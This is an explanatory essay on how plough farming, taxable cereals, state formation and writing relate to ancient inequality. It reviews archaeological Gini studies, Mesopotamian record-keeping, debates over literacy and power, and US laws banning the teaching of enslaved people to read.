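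Bowles and Fochesato also checked their result against recent small-scale societies. Anthropologists who had worked in each society judged how much a household's well-being depended on material wealth. Bowles and Fochesato used the link between those judgements and inequality to predict that a shift to land-limited farming would raise the Gini by 0.242, close to the 0.222 in the ancient data. This match is weak support for their result, because the link is so uncertain that the same calculation allows anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.5.

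The ancient figures are uncertain too. In a larger collection of estimates, the 95% interval around a typical archaeological Gini was 0.377 wide, more than the gap between labour-limited and land-limited sites. Averaging many sites reduces random error, but not an error that affects all the adjustments in the same way. Bowles and Fochesato describe many of their inferences, and the account as a whole, as "plausible conjectures rather than tested hypotheses".

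### Why the plough may have needed the state and slavery

High inequality had appeared before and then disappeared. At Provadia, near the Black Sea, people made salt ingots between about 5400 and 4200 BCE and traded them across the Balkans, where they served as currency. The settlement had a three-metre wall, and some local graves contained unusually rich goods. Then the salt springs dried up and the inhabitants left. Bowles and Fochesato suggest that if the plough had produced the same kind of wealth, the resulting inequality might also have been temporary.

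Bowles and Fochesato think that ordinary people often resisted. They use a computer simulation to show how the early farming villages that the archaeologist Ian Hodder calls "aggressively egalitarian" might have worked. Simulated villagers meet in pairs to divide food. "Sharers" split it or give way, "grabbers" try to take everything, and "civics" share with anyone who shares but join forces against grabbers. When civics are numerous, grabbers usually lose. But when nobody is grabbing, civics and sharers behave identically, so the number of civics can fall by chance without anyone noticing. Grabbers then prosper until their village, weakened by internal fights, loses out to a more cooperative one. In one simulated group, the Gini rose above 0.5 three times in 9,000 years and fell back each time. The simulation shows that resistance could produce this pattern, but not whether it did so in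 real villages.

Early farmers still hunted, so they had weapons that could kill a would-be ruler from a distance. Bowles and Fochesato argue that a wealthy class needed organised force to protect its property against people armed this way. They trace the beginnings of this force to what they call proto-states, where an elite governed from palaces through kinship and personal loyalty. The rulers of Mesopotamian proto-states had to bargain with councils and assemblies and had no monopoly on force, though later states came closer to having one.

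Slavery made labour into property. A free person can work only so many hours, but an owner could accumulate enslaved people and leave them to heirs. In an example from Bowles and Fochesato, one owner has ten units of land and 19 enslaved people, while ten free households have one unit of land each. The Gini coefficient for land is 0.78 if the enslaved people are included as owning none. It rises to 0.87 if they are also counted as the owner's property, each with the same market value as a unit of land. Bowles and Fochesato's estimates for the Roman Empire are the highest in the collection, even though they don't count enslaved people as property.

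The order of events supports part of this argument. Inequality rose before proto-states formed, so early rulers can't have caused the first increase. It is harder to tell how much they added, because the data include no labour-limited proto-states to compare with the land-limited ones. Bowles and Fochesato acknowledge this, and that the two kinds of stateless society probably differed in customs as well as farming. They conclude that the changes in farming and government may have been "jointly necessary and sufficient" for enduring inequality. The Pueblo farmers had no ploughs, but their case is compatible with the broader idea, since good maize land had become scarce there too.

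### Ploughs without a lasting rise in the Carpathian Basin

The most direct challenge comes from *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, in which Paul Duffy and colleagues studied 110 sites in and around present-day Hungary, dating from about 6000 to 1000 BCE. The mean Gini for house sizes was 0.209. It was 0.210 for the earlier sites and 0.202 for the later ones, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.757). The most unequal villages, with Ginis of about 0.6, were two small settlements from the middle of the fifth millennium BCE, long before the Bronze Age.

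Cemeteries there show a similar pattern. Their average Gini barely changed between about 5200 and 1000 BCE, rising from 0.73 to 0.75. But the gap between the most and least equal cemeteries grew from 0.02 in the Late Neolithic to 0.26 in the Bronze Age, so some communities seem to have tolerated much more inequality than others.

Duffy and colleagues suggest several ways that people limited inequality. They buried valuables with the dead and put spare labour into shared projects, especially huge ditches around their settlements. They also moved away. The typical lifespan of a settlement fell from 398 years in the earlier period to 214 in the later one, which may mean that communities split up when tensions grew. But settlements could have become shorter-lived for other reasons, and people may have been forced to dig the ditches.

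The results for houses have a serious gap from about 3800 to 2000 BCE, when people lived in dwellings that left few traces. Inequality rose during those centuries in Bowles and Fochesato's data. A temporary rise in the Carpathian Basin would not show up in the house data, although an enduring one should still appear after 2000 BCE. The evidence for that later period is thin, with only 11 house Ginis from the Bronze Age against 51 from the Neolithic. But the Bronze Age Ginis are low even though they come from prominent places such as fortified settlement mounds, where archaeologists would expect the most inequality.

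The difference between the two sets of figures is also smaller than it appears, because Duffy and colleagues corrected for small samples but did not convert house sizes into estimates of total wealth. That conversion can make a large difference. For the houses of ice-age mammoth hunters on the Russian Plain, Bowles and Fochesato adjusted a raw Gini of 0.14 to 0.224, which is 1.6 times as high. The same factor would raise the Carpathian mean to about 0.33, close to the 0.355 for labour-limited farmers. Including people without property could raise it further, to 0.46 if a fifth of households owned nothing. This adjustment matters most for later societies with many landless or enslaved people, so part of the rise that Bowles and Fochesato report depends on how many such people there were. House sizes could also miss wealth held in livestock. If herds were the main form of wealth in the Bronze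 Age basin, some rich families could have lived in modest homes, though Duffy and colleagues found little evidence of this.

Even after these corrections, the Carpathian farmers look labour-limited. Duffy and colleagues think that these farmers may have used ploughs widely in the third and second millennia BCE but seldom ran short of land. Most lived in settlements of a few hundred people, whereas the inhabitants of Mesopotamian cities competed for the fields within reach. This is a problem for Bowles and Fochesato's argument that the plough itself made land scarce, because in the Carpathian Basin it apparently did not. They can reply that they never thought the plough was sufficient by itself, and the basin had nothing like a Mesopotamian proto-state for most of this period. But if the plough raises inequality only where land is already in demand, population and cities explain much of what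 the theory attributes to the plough. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* also supports this explanation, since it shows no clear match between animal traction and unequal housing.

### War and the persistence of inequality

Fortified settlements provide some evidence on why inequality lasted in some regions but not others. In *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, Mark McCoy and colleagues compared western Asia with south-eastern North America. In western Asia, fortified sites became more unequal than open ones between about 4300 and 2100 BCE, and remained so. In south-eastern North America, fortified sites also became more unequal than open ones around 1000 CE, when the Gini coefficient at Cahokia reached 0.498, but this pattern had reversed by about 1250.

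McCoy and colleagues link the start of each rise in inequality to how societies were governed. Where power was less collective, fortified sites were more unequal than open ones. The average Gini in these societies was 0.406 at fortified sites and 0.299 at open ones in western Asia, and 0.270 and 0.200 in south-eastern North America. In western Asia, once the change was complete, every site with inner walls around one part of the settlement had a Gini above 0.55. McCoy and colleagues believe that the richest groups built these citadels to protect themselves from their neighbours as well as from invaders.

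They think farming best explains why the rise lasted in only one region. Land-limited farming appeared in western Asia as the change began and then became dominant, while every society in their south-eastern North American sample was labour-limited. When conditions there worsened, people could move to other land.

This fits the idea that inequality lasts when scarce land and concentrated power occur together. However, the two regions compared also differed in many other ways, including their animals and metals, and drought and floods may have contributed to the decline around Cahokia. McCoy and colleagues say they can't separate the causes. The study is also not a fully independent test of the plough theory, because its distinction between land-limited and labour-limited farming comes from earlier work by Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles.

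### Inequality that a Gini does not capture

The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality*, doubts that wealth inequality rose in the Bronze Age and then stayed at a Gini coefficient near 0.7 with no clear trend. Technology and government have changed enormously since 3000 BCE, and if none of that affected the Gini, he argues, the Gini may be a poor summary of how people lived. Two societies can have the same Gini while one uses far more violence to maintain that inequality. Bowles and Fochesato partly agree, since they warn that their figures don't measure inequality as people experienced it.

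DeLong also points out that a Gini compares every household with every other, although people don't meet at random. Suppose a village has one rich household and nine equally poor ones. If all ten deal with one another equally often, the rich household takes part in a fifth of all dealings. If the poor households depend on it for land, loans and work, and rarely deal with one another, it takes part in nearly all of them. The Gini is the same in both cases, but the rich household has much more power in the second. The plough theory predicts a change of this kind, as independent farmers become tenants and hired workers. Archaeologists could miss much of this change if they looked only at house sizes.

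Household Ginis also don't measure inequality between husbands and wives. The economist Ester Boserup argued that ploughing, which rewards physical strength, gave men control of field work and pushed women towards the home. Bowles and Fochesato cite a test of this idea by Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). It found that a tradition of plough farming, compared with hoe farming, is associated with values and practices that favour greater inequality between men and women.

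The main objection to a causal reading is that societies with ploughs also tended to differ from others in their crops, inheritance rules and governments. In Goody's account, where families passed land to their own children, marriage became a way of combining estates, and parents had more reason to control whom their daughters married. If so, the plough would have affected women mainly through property, and inheritance rules could have weakened or strengthened the effect. To separate this from Boserup's explanation, researchers would need to compare plough-farming societies with similar field work but different rules about who could own and inherit land.

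## Taxable grain, written accounts and the first states

Early rulers needed an income, and in the first states much of it was food. Several scholars argue that rulers could collect food on a large scale only where people lived on cereals such as wheat, barley, rice or maize. Their explanation is that cereals have high appropriability, meaning that someone other than the producer can easily see, measure, store and take them.

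Wheat ripens at a predictable time and in full view, so a tax collector can estimate the harvest before the farmer reaps it. The family has to store the grain to eat until the next harvest. The collector can measure out a share, cart it away and feed it to soldiers months later. Cassava, a tropical root, is much harder to tax. Farmers can leave it in the ground and dig it up in any season, so a collector would have to find it and dig it up, then use it within days before it rots. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy for the calories they provide.

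Farmers sometimes choose crops because they are harder to steal. Women in Malawi, especially single women, often prefer bitter, toxic varieties of cassava, even though they take more work to process, because thieves are less likely to take them. During the Dutch Wars of 1557–1609, villagers along the Spanish army's route started growing potatoes after they found that soldiers wouldn't dig for food while there was grain in the barns.

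### How taxation could come before surplus

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) collect these examples in *The Origin of the State* as part of their argument against the surplus theory, which holds that a food surplus comes before an elite. They argue that better harvests normally lead to more people, who eat the extra food. In their view, an elite can create a surplus by taking grain from farmers who have none to spare.

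Suppose, for example, that N farmers on a fixed area of land harvest 10√N units of grain and that each needs one unit to live. The population grows until nothing is left over, which happens at 100 farmers and 100 units. An elite then starts to take 20% of every harvest. The population falls, and because fewer people share the same land, each of them produces more. It settles at 64 farmers, who harvest 80 units, keep 64 and hand over 16, a surplus that didn't exist before the elite began to tax.

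The economists' formal model adds bandits and a choice of crops. Farmers can grow tubers, which nobody can take from them, or cereals, which both bandits and rulers can take. If a plot yields 100 units of cereals or 70 of tubers, a farmer will grow cereals even if it means losing almost 30% of the grain. If the plot yields 95 units of tubers, the farmer will switch to tubers rather than lose more than 5% of the grain. A ruler must pay a fixed cost to keep bandits away, so a state can survive only where cereals are much more productive than tubers. Farmers in the model are better off under a selfish ruler than among bandits, but only because the model assumes that the ruler protects them fully and keeps to the promised tax rate.

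The political scientist James Scott takes a less favourable view of rulers in *Against the Grain* (2017). He also argues that cereals suited tax collectors, but Opie and Atkinson, in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, say he sees the first states as, in effect, protection rackets. Scott points out that the earliest large permanent settlements grew up in wetlands and lived overwhelmingly on wetland resources, with little need for grain. If he is right, people could settle in large numbers without a state. In earlier work on South-East Asia, he described hill peoples who stayed out of reach of the rice-growing valley states by foraging, moving their fields and growing root crops.

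### Testing grain against fertile land

Mayshar and colleagues tested their theory on 1,248 societies in the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of mostly pre-industrial societies. The Atlas ranks political authority on five levels, from none above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked 0.70 levels higher on average than other societies. This comparison can't establish that growing cereals caused the difference, since rulers may have made their subjects grow grain.

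The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, which here means something that influences the choice of crop but affects political authority only through that choice. Their instrument was the difference between the calories that the best cereal and the best root or tuber could yield in the local climate. They worked in two steps:

grain = b₁(cereal advantage) + b₂(land productivity) + other factors

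authority = a₁(predicted grain) + a₂(land productivity) + other factors

The first equation uses natural conditions to predict which societies grow grain. The second uses that prediction in place of the actual crop, to remove rulers' influence on farming from the estimate. By this estimate, relying on cereals raised authority by more than one level, equivalent to the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Land productivity had no significant effect once the crop was taken into account. Growing cereals was also associated with heavier taxes, but data were available for only 56 societies.

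But climate may affect politics in other ways. Tubers grow mainly in the tropics, where disease could also have hindered states. Mayshar and colleagues adjusted for many such factors but acknowledge that they can't rule out all of them. The advantage of cereals is also hard to separate from the general productivity of land, because the two are closely correlated (slightly below 0.8). About 69% of the Atlas's descriptions date from the first half of the twentieth century, some 5,000 years after the first states.

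Two other tests cover earlier periods. Mayshar and colleagues divided the land of the Old World into one-degree squares and looked for cities founded before 400 CE. They found at least one in 21% of the squares where wild relatives of cereals could grow but those of roots and tubers could not, and in 1.3% of the rest. The second test treats the exchange of crops after Columbus reached the Americas as a natural experiment. Before 1500, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, which also had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes. The Old World had the other main cereals but, of the main roots and tubers, only yams. The exchange changed which crops grew best in each place. Across the territories of 151 modern countries, more political hierarchy developed where the advantage of cereals rose more, and there was no sign of such a difference in the five centuries before.

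The timing of this last result raises doubts, because most of the change came in the sixteenth century, but Mayshar and colleagues say that Europeans and Africans adopted American crops only in the seventeenth. Colonial conquest is an obvious alternative explanation. When Mayshar and colleagues left out colonies, the estimate shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant. Their main result also held when they left out the years from 1500 to 1750. Conquest may therefore explain part of the pattern, but it can't easily explain all of it.

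Individual cases can also be interpreted in more than one way. When the sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century, food supplies, the population and the number of pigs grew, but no state formed. This is good evidence that abundant food is not enough to produce a state. In the Congo, a Bushong leader promoted maize and turned his people into a kingdom, while the Lele across the river avoided cereals and resisted rule. Mayshar and colleagues take this as support for their theory. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson cite it as evidence that political change comes before changes in farming, and the order of events seems to favour their view, since a leader introduced the crop.

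A rival theory holds that states form where people can't leave. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that defeated villagers in Amazonia could move elsewhere and live about as well as before, whereas desert, mountains and sea trapped those in the valleys of Peru. The Pueblo farmers who ran out of good land to move to faced a similar problem. *The Origins of States* describes a recent test by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared each area's productivity with that of its surroundings. They found that states were much more likely to form where the two differed sharply, as in the Nile valley. Mayshar and colleagues object that people on Pacific islands were also trapped but built no comparable states, a difference they attribute to tuber farming. The Nile valley had both grain and surrounding desert, so it fits either theory.

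### From clay tokens to written accounts

An official who handles grain from hundreds of households can't remember who has delivered what. Archaeologists can trace how record-keeping developed to solve this problem in southern Mesopotamia during the fourth millennium BCE, especially at the city of Uruk. People in western Asia had long made small clay tokens in the shape of cones, balls and discs. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that these were counters and that each shape stood for an amount of some good. Officials later enclosed tokens in hollow clay balls, or envelopes, and rolled a carved seal over the surface, so nobody could change the count without breaking the clay.

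Some officials also pressed marks into the outside of the envelope to show what it held. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, and a flat tablet with marks and a seal would serve as well. By about 3200 BCE, scribes at Uruk were adding signs for goods, places and officials, in a system that scholars call proto-cuneiform. The periods when people used tokens, envelopes and tablets overlapped, however, and many of the older tokens may have had nothing to do with accounts.

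About 85% of the early tablets from Uruk are administrative. Most of the others are word lists that trainee scribes copied, and none of the tablets are letters, laws or stories. The number signs were also specialised for accounts. The same round mark stood for ten when scribes counted sheep but for six basic units when they measured barley.

One tablet from around 3000 BCE records roughly 29,000 measures of barley, or about 135,000 litres, over 37 months. Scholars read some of its signs as "Kushim", the name or title of the official responsible, and another sign seems to connect the barley with brewing. The scribe did not record who had grown the barley or on what terms, so it could have been a tax, a rent, or the harvest from a temple's own fields. Tablets like this are strong evidence that large institutions at Uruk used writing to control food and labour, but weaker evidence that they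 taxed independent farmers.

### Which came first

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (2025), Christopher Opie and Quentin Atkinson tried to establish the order in which these developments usually appeared. Related societies often resemble each other because they inherited the same customs, so treating them as separate cases exaggerates the evidence. Opie and Atkinson accounted for this by placing 868 societies from the Ethnographic Atlas on a family tree of the world's languages. Their data on writing came from a sample of 186 societies, with information on taxes for only 83 of them.

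They took two traits at a time and recorded each as present or absent. They counted a society as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community. With grain and the state, a society could have neither, grain alone, a state alone, or both. They then used a statistical model to estimate how readily societies moved between these conditions along the branches of the tree. If grain had no influence, states should form equally readily with and without it. Because nobody knows the true tree, they ran the analysis over 1,000 possible versions.

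| Change | Condition | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state forms | Grain is the main crop | 0 | 0.07 |
| A state forms | Farming is intensive | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Farming becomes intensive | There is a state | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Regular taxes begin | Grain is the main crop | 0 | 0.09 |
| Writing begins | There are regular taxes | 0 | 0.06 |
| A state forms | There is writing | 0.02 | 0.17 |
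| Writing begins | There is a state | 0.01 | 0.15 |

In this study, intensive farming means irrigating or using methods such as fertiliser to shorten fallow periods. It looks more like a result of the state than its cause. States adopted it at about six times the rate of other societies, whereas intensive farming only doubled the rate at which states formed. Grain seems to have come before both states and taxes, and taxes before writing. Writing and the state each made the other more likely to develop, and in the model states showed no tendency to lose writing once they had it. These results fit Scott's account better than the surplus theory.

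The zeros in the table are uncertain. In the data, 14 states relied mainly on roots, fruit or vegetables. If states never form without grain, all 14 must have relied on grain first and changed crops later. In a separate analysis of non-grain crops, Opie and Atkinson found that states formed at a rate of 0.04 whether or not a society relied on those crops. Since farming societies that don't rely on grain usually rely on one of these crops, that result is hard to reconcile with a rate of zero. Most of the 14 states were in tropical Africa and belonged to the Atlantic–Congo language family. When Opie and Atkinson studied that family alone, they found no link between states and any of the kinds of farming they tested.

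Another difficulty is that scripts, crops and forms of government often pass between peoples who speak unrelated languages, which the model does not explicitly represent. Opie and Atkinson reran the model assuming that the ancestors of the ten largest language families had neither of the traits under study, and most results held. But when they allowed those ancestors to have grain, the evidence linking grain with taxes became weak. They also took their measure of the state from the same Atlas as Mayshar and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

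### Unequal houses in Mesopotamian cities

Grain and writing may have helped rulers collect taxes without making their subjects more unequal. The best recent evidence on this comes from *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* (Chelazzi and Lawrence, 2026), a study of 1,852 buildings at 80 sites from about 13,100 to 580 BCE. Chelazzi and Lawrence tested whether larger settlements had larger houses, as some models of cities predict. They found no such relationship in the Neolithic, but by the Bronze Age, a settlement ten times the area of another had houses about 1.8 times as large on average.

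Larger settlements were also more unequal, but only in states and empires. In those societies, sites under ten hectares had a mean Gini of 0.285, close to the average for societies with little political hierarchy, while larger sites averaged 0.551. Settlements with unusually large houses for a settlement of their size were no more unequal than others. Chelazzi and Lawrence conclude that political institutions, more than productivity, determined how the gains from city life were shared.

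| City | Period | Hectares | House-size Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Salabikh | Third millennium BCE | 10 | 0.31 |
| Tell Asmar | Third millennium BCE | 132 | 0.51 |
| Ur | Early second millennium BCE | 100 | about 0.72 |
| Babylon | First millennium BCE | 900 | 0.84 |
| Assur | First millennium BCE | 73 | 0.90 |

Chelazzi and Lawrence suggest that in the third millennium, temples, palaces and communities shared authority and redistributed goods, which limited differences between houses. After the Ur III state collapsed at the end of that millennium, palaces and temples handed more work to semi-independent operators, and cities became more unequal. On this account, the most unequal cities came more than a thousand years after the first tablets, so writing alone is a poor explanation for them.

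Fochesato and Bowles adjust Ginis for house size to estimate Ginis for wealth. Their average multiplier of 1.52 would raise Tell Asmar's Gini to about 0.78, so wealth there may already have been very unequal. But the same multiplier would raise Assur's to 1.37, and a Gini can't exceed 1, so the multiplier can't hold for the most unequal cities. The exact ranking of the later cities also means little, because each city's figure is based on between 27 and 60 buildings.

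The largest gap in the evidence is in southern Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium, when Uruk grew and its scribes began to write. Chelazzi and Lawrence's data include almost no houses from that place and period, so the data can't show whether inequality rose with the first written accounts.

House sizes are even weaker evidence of who ruled. Chelazzi and Lawrence leave out obvious public and religious buildings, so a temple could own half a city's fields and feed hundreds of dependent workers without affecting the Gini. Assur has the highest Gini in their sample, but by the time those houses were occupied it was mainly a religious centre, and the Assyrian kings governed from Kalhu and later Nineveh. Texts are better evidence of who commanded whom, but they mostly present the view of the institutions that employed the scribes.

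### States without writing, and laws against creditors

Rulers could govern without writing. In Opie and Atkinson's sample, six of the 27 states had none, and the Inka ran an empire with records on knotted cords. A large state seems to need some reliable way of keeping accounts, and writing was one of several.

Sixteen societies in the same sample had writing but no state, though many may have borrowed writing from a neighbour. The Indus cities are harder to classify. Between about 2600 and 1900 BCE, their inhabitants carved short strings of signs, usually about five signs long, mostly on seals. Nobody has deciphered them, and some scholars doubt that they represent a language. The cities had standard weights, which suggests some central coordination, but archaeologists have found no royal tombs and no building that they agree was a palace. Scott counts the Indus valley among the earliest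 grain states. If it had no state, a large grain-growing society used seals and standard weights for centuries without one.

Mesopotamian rulers also used writing to restrain the powerful. Around 2350 BCE, Urukagina of Lagash claimed in his inscriptions to have stopped officials from seizing people's animals and overcharging for burials. The laws of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BCE, excused farmers from paying a grain debt in a year when flood or drought ruined their crop. They also freed a debtor's wife or children after three years of work for a creditor. Judges seldom cited these laws in surviving records, so historians disagree about how far courts enforced them.

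Debt cancellations probably had more practical effect. Babylonian kings periodically wiped out unpaid taxes and many private loans of barley and silver, and freed people who had become bonded to their creditors. King Ammi-saduqa's edict of around 1646 BCE left commercial loans in force but targeted lenders who had disguised ordinary loans as sales, which suggests that creditors were using written contracts to evade earlier cancellations.

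Kings had their own reasons to free debtors, since a farmer who owed all his labour to a creditor was of little use to them as a taxpayer or soldier. Debt cancellation could therefore weaken private domination while strengthening royal rule. The relief was temporary, and kings had to repeat it as new debts built up. Cancellations did not make cities equal, as Ur had a house-size Gini of about 0.72 in the same broad period. Without them, however, more families might have permanently lost their land and freedom.

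## Literacy as a divide between social groups

Few of the Babylonian farmers who owed barley could have read the tablets that recorded their debts. The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued in his memoir *Tristes Tropiques* (1955) that the main use of writing was to keep people in subjection (extracted in *Levi Strauss on the functions of writing*). *Academic Autobiography (2e)* (Lafleur, 2012) retells the episode behind the idea, which took place in 1938 among the Nambikwara, a people of the Brazilian interior who had no writing.

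The anthropologist handed out paper and pencils, and most people drew wavy lines to imitate his note-taking. Their chief asked for a pad. When the anthropologist asked him a question, the chief drew some lines, showed them as his answer and explained aloud what they supposedly meant. Later, during an exchange of gifts, he pretended to read from a scribbled sheet what the visitors owed in return.

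Lévi-Strauss decided that the chief had recognised writing as a source of authority without knowing how it worked. He then pointed out that people had domesticated plants and animals without writing, and that knowledge grew little in the five thousand years after its invention. The one thing that had always accompanied writing, he argued, was the growth of cities and empires that sorted people into castes or classes. He concluded that "the primary function of written communication is to facilitate slavery", and that its use for learning or pleasure was secondary. The French word he used, *asservissement*, covers subjection of any kind.

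The anecdote is poor evidence for such a broad claim. The man was already chief, he could not write, and his prestige came from dealing with a foreigner who had goods to give away. The trick also failed, since most of his followers soon deserted him. The historical argument is stronger, because Mesopotamian officials did develop writing to keep accounts. But some societies had writing without a state, and the Inka ran an empire without a conventional script.

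The philosopher Jacques Derrida replied to Lévi-Strauss in 1966. According to Kingston University's *Synopsis of Jacques Derrida, ‘Nature, Culture, Écriture’*, he thought that Lévi-Strauss had defined writing too narrowly and so imagined that an outsider with a pencil had corrupted an innocent people. The Nambikwara already drew zigzags on gourds and forbade the use of personal names. Derrida counted such practices as writing in a broad sense, and believed that violence and hierarchy were as old as writing in this sense. He also argued that Lévi-Strauss confused political authority with exploitation, and that writing makes law and liberty possible as well as bondage. *The kind of writing* defends Lévi-Strauss, arguing that Derrida misinterpreted him.

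Derrida's broad definition makes his main argument hard to test, because every society has writing in that sense. His distinction between authority and exploitation is more useful. A king can use the same list of households to conscript labourers or to cancel their debts, and Babylonian kings did both.

### How scribes kept their advantage

A literate group can stay small if literacy takes years to learn. At Nippur, in southern Mesopotamia, excavators found about 1,400 tablets and fragments, mostly school exercises, in a modest house that a teacher used in the eighteenth century BCE. Pupils began by pressing single wedges into clay, then learned signs, personal names and long lists of words, followed by multiplication tables, model contracts and finally literature in Sumerian, which hardly anyone still spoke at home. Only families that could do without a son's labour for years could give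 him this education. *The Satire of the Trades*, an Egyptian text that pupils copied for centuries, describes the misery of potters, farmers and washermen and says that a scribe will have no overseer.

John Baines and Christopher Eyre estimated in *Four Notes on Literacy* (1983) that about 1% of ancient Egyptians could read in most periods. Nobody counted readers at the time, so they based the figure on the likely number of officials and elite tombs. This makes it mainly an estimate of the size of the administration, and it leaves out people who could manage a short letter. At Deir el-Medina, a village of craftsmen who decorated royal tombs, as many as 40% of the men may have been literate. The village was unusual, but it shows how much literacy in one community could differ from the national average.

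The difficulty of a script also depends on what people want to write. A Babylonian scholar needed several hundred signs, but merchants from Assur who traded in Anatolia in the nineteenth century BCE needed far fewer. Many of these merchants, including some women, seem to have written their own letters. Training scribes for years in a dead language was therefore partly a choice, and it kept their profession exclusive as well as learned.

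Governments could keep using a difficult script even when an easier one was available. In 1446, King Sejong of Korea issued a 28-letter alphabet, explaining that ordinary people could not express their concerns in Chinese characters. Senior scholars had already protested the alphabet. Korean officials kept using Chinese for state business until 1894, so people who knew only the alphabet remained outside the government.

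Literate people gained most where ownership depended on a document. A Babylonian who could not read his contract had to trust the scribe and the witnesses. Scribes often enclosed the tablet in a clay envelope with the same text, which protected both parties from later tampering but not from a scribe who wrote down the wrong terms. In England in 1381, rebels burned the rolls in which landlords recorded what unfree tenants owed them. In 1377, though, villagers from about forty places had bought certified extracts from Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086, hoping to prove that they were exempt from labour services, but the government rejected their claim. These villagers needed someone to read for them, but they knew that a record could help tenants as well as landlords.

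A group could monopolise knowledge, whether or not it was written down, by controlling who was allowed to learn it. In India, Brahmins passed on the sacred Vedas by memory for centuries, and one early law book prescribes pouring molten metal into the ears of a low-caste man who listens to them being recited. Nobody knows whether anyone carried out that punishment.

### Laws against teaching enslaved people to read

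White legislators in the US South wrote that kind of exclusion into law. *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free* (Monaghan, 2000) shows that they first banned only writing and did not ban reading for almost a century. South Carolina passed its first ban in 1740, the year after the Stono Rebellion, in which 44 enslaved Africans and 21 white people died. The law's text mentions only writing, although many modern historians have reported that it also prohibited reading.

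The ban covered writing because anyone who could write could forge the signed passes that enslaved people had to carry when they left their owner's land. Each pass gave the bearer's name, home and permitted hours. Slaveholders associated reading with the Bible, which they expected to teach obedience. Three years after the ban, an Anglican clergyman openly founded a school in Charles Town where an enslaved teenager named Harry taught up to seventy pupils to read. Harry kept the school going until 1768.

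Slaveholders turned against teaching enslaved people to read after 1820, as abolitionist pamphlets reached the South. In 1829, David Walker, a free Black clothes dealer in Boston, cited the Bible and the Declaration of Independence to argue for emancipation in his *Appeal*. Sixty copies turned up in Savannah, and Georgia passed the first complete ban on such teaching that December.

| State and year | What the law banned | Main penalties |
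|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1740 | Teaching enslaved people to write, or using them as scribes | £100 fine |
| Georgia, 1770 | Teaching them to write or to read handwriting | £20 fine |
| Georgia, 1829 | Teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write | Fine or whipping for Black teachers; up to $500 and jail for white ones |
| Louisiana, 1830 | Teaching enslaved people to read or write | 1 to 12 months in jail |
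| North Carolina, 1830–31 | Teaching enslaved people to read or write | 39 lashes for enslaved teachers; fine or jail for free ones |
| Virginia, 1831 | Classes for free Black people; teaching enslaved people for pay | 20 lashes for free Black pupils; fines for white teachers |
| Alabama, 1831–32 | Teaching any Black person to read or write | Fine of $250 to $500 |
| South Carolina, 1834 | Teaching any Black person to read or write | Up to 50 lashes for Black teachers; up to six months in jail for white ones |

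The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Prevent all Persons from Teaching Slaves to Read* made an exception for "the use of figures", so enslaved workers could still be taught arithmetic. The Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History* points out that Virginia, Georgia, Louisiana and North Carolina passed their bans months before Nat Turner's revolt, although histories often link the bans to it. Turner was a literate preacher whose followers killed 55 white people in Virginia in August 1831. Besides preventing rebellion, the bans helped protect the claim that Black people were inferior. *Literacy and Anti-Literacy Laws* observes that many white southerners could not read either, so literate Black people embarrassed anyone who made that claim.

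Courts seem to have tried few cases. South Carolina offered informers half the fine, which suggests that officials did not expect to find secret schools on their own. The South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes* describes enforcement of the colony's rules before 1740 as often haphazard. One of the best-known prosecutions came in 1854, when a Virginia court jailed Margaret Douglass, a white woman, for a month because she had taught free Black children. Owners did most of the punishing. Interviewed in the 1930s, people who had lived under slavery recalled whippings, and some had heard of owners who cut off the fingers of people caught writing.

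Some enslaved people learned to read and write anyway. Susie King Taylor, as an enslaved child in Savannah in the 1850s, wrapped her books in paper on the way to a secret school so that the police would not see them. In Baltimore, Frederick Douglass traded bread with poor white boys for reading lessons and practised letters he had seen on ship's timbers. In 1836 he forged passes for himself and several friends, which the law of 1740 was meant to prevent, but someone betrayed their plan to escape. The historian W. E. B. Du Bois estimated that about 5% of enslaved people could read by 1860.

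It is unclear how much the bans contributed to that low figure. Maryland, where Douglass learned to read, never passed one. The legal writer George Stroud remarked in 1827, before any state had banned all reading lessons, that an enslaved person who learned to read must be a prodigy, because the law left them no time of their own. Slavery itself may have kept more people illiterate than the statutes did. After emancipation, illiteracy among Black Americans fell from about 80% in 1870 to 30% in 1910.

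Southern states then made literacy a qualification for voting. Louisiana adopted a literacy or property test in 1898 and exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote in 1867. Nearly all the exempted men were white. The number of registered Black voters in the state fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Many of the men who lost the vote could read. White officials ran the tests and decided who passed, so learning to read gave Black voters little protection.

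### Whether literacy changes how people think

These restrictions all concerned what a reader could do, but a more ambitious theory holds that literacy changes how people reason, which would give readers an advantage that no law could remove. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt proposed it in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963). They argued that people without writing unconsciously adjust the past to suit the present. For example, around 1900 the Gonja of northern Ghana told British officials that the founder of their state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two divisions had disappeared, and in the story the founder had five sons.

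Goody and Watt believed that the Greek alphabet, which was easy enough for many citizens to learn, let people compare statements side by side, notice contradictions, and develop history, logic and scepticism of authority. They also linked it to Athenian democracy. But William Harris, in *Ancient Literacy* (1989), estimated that perhaps 5 to 10% of the population of Athens and its territory was literate. If he is right, an easy script did not produce a mostly literate society, and most Athenians who voted in the assembly may have read little or nothing.

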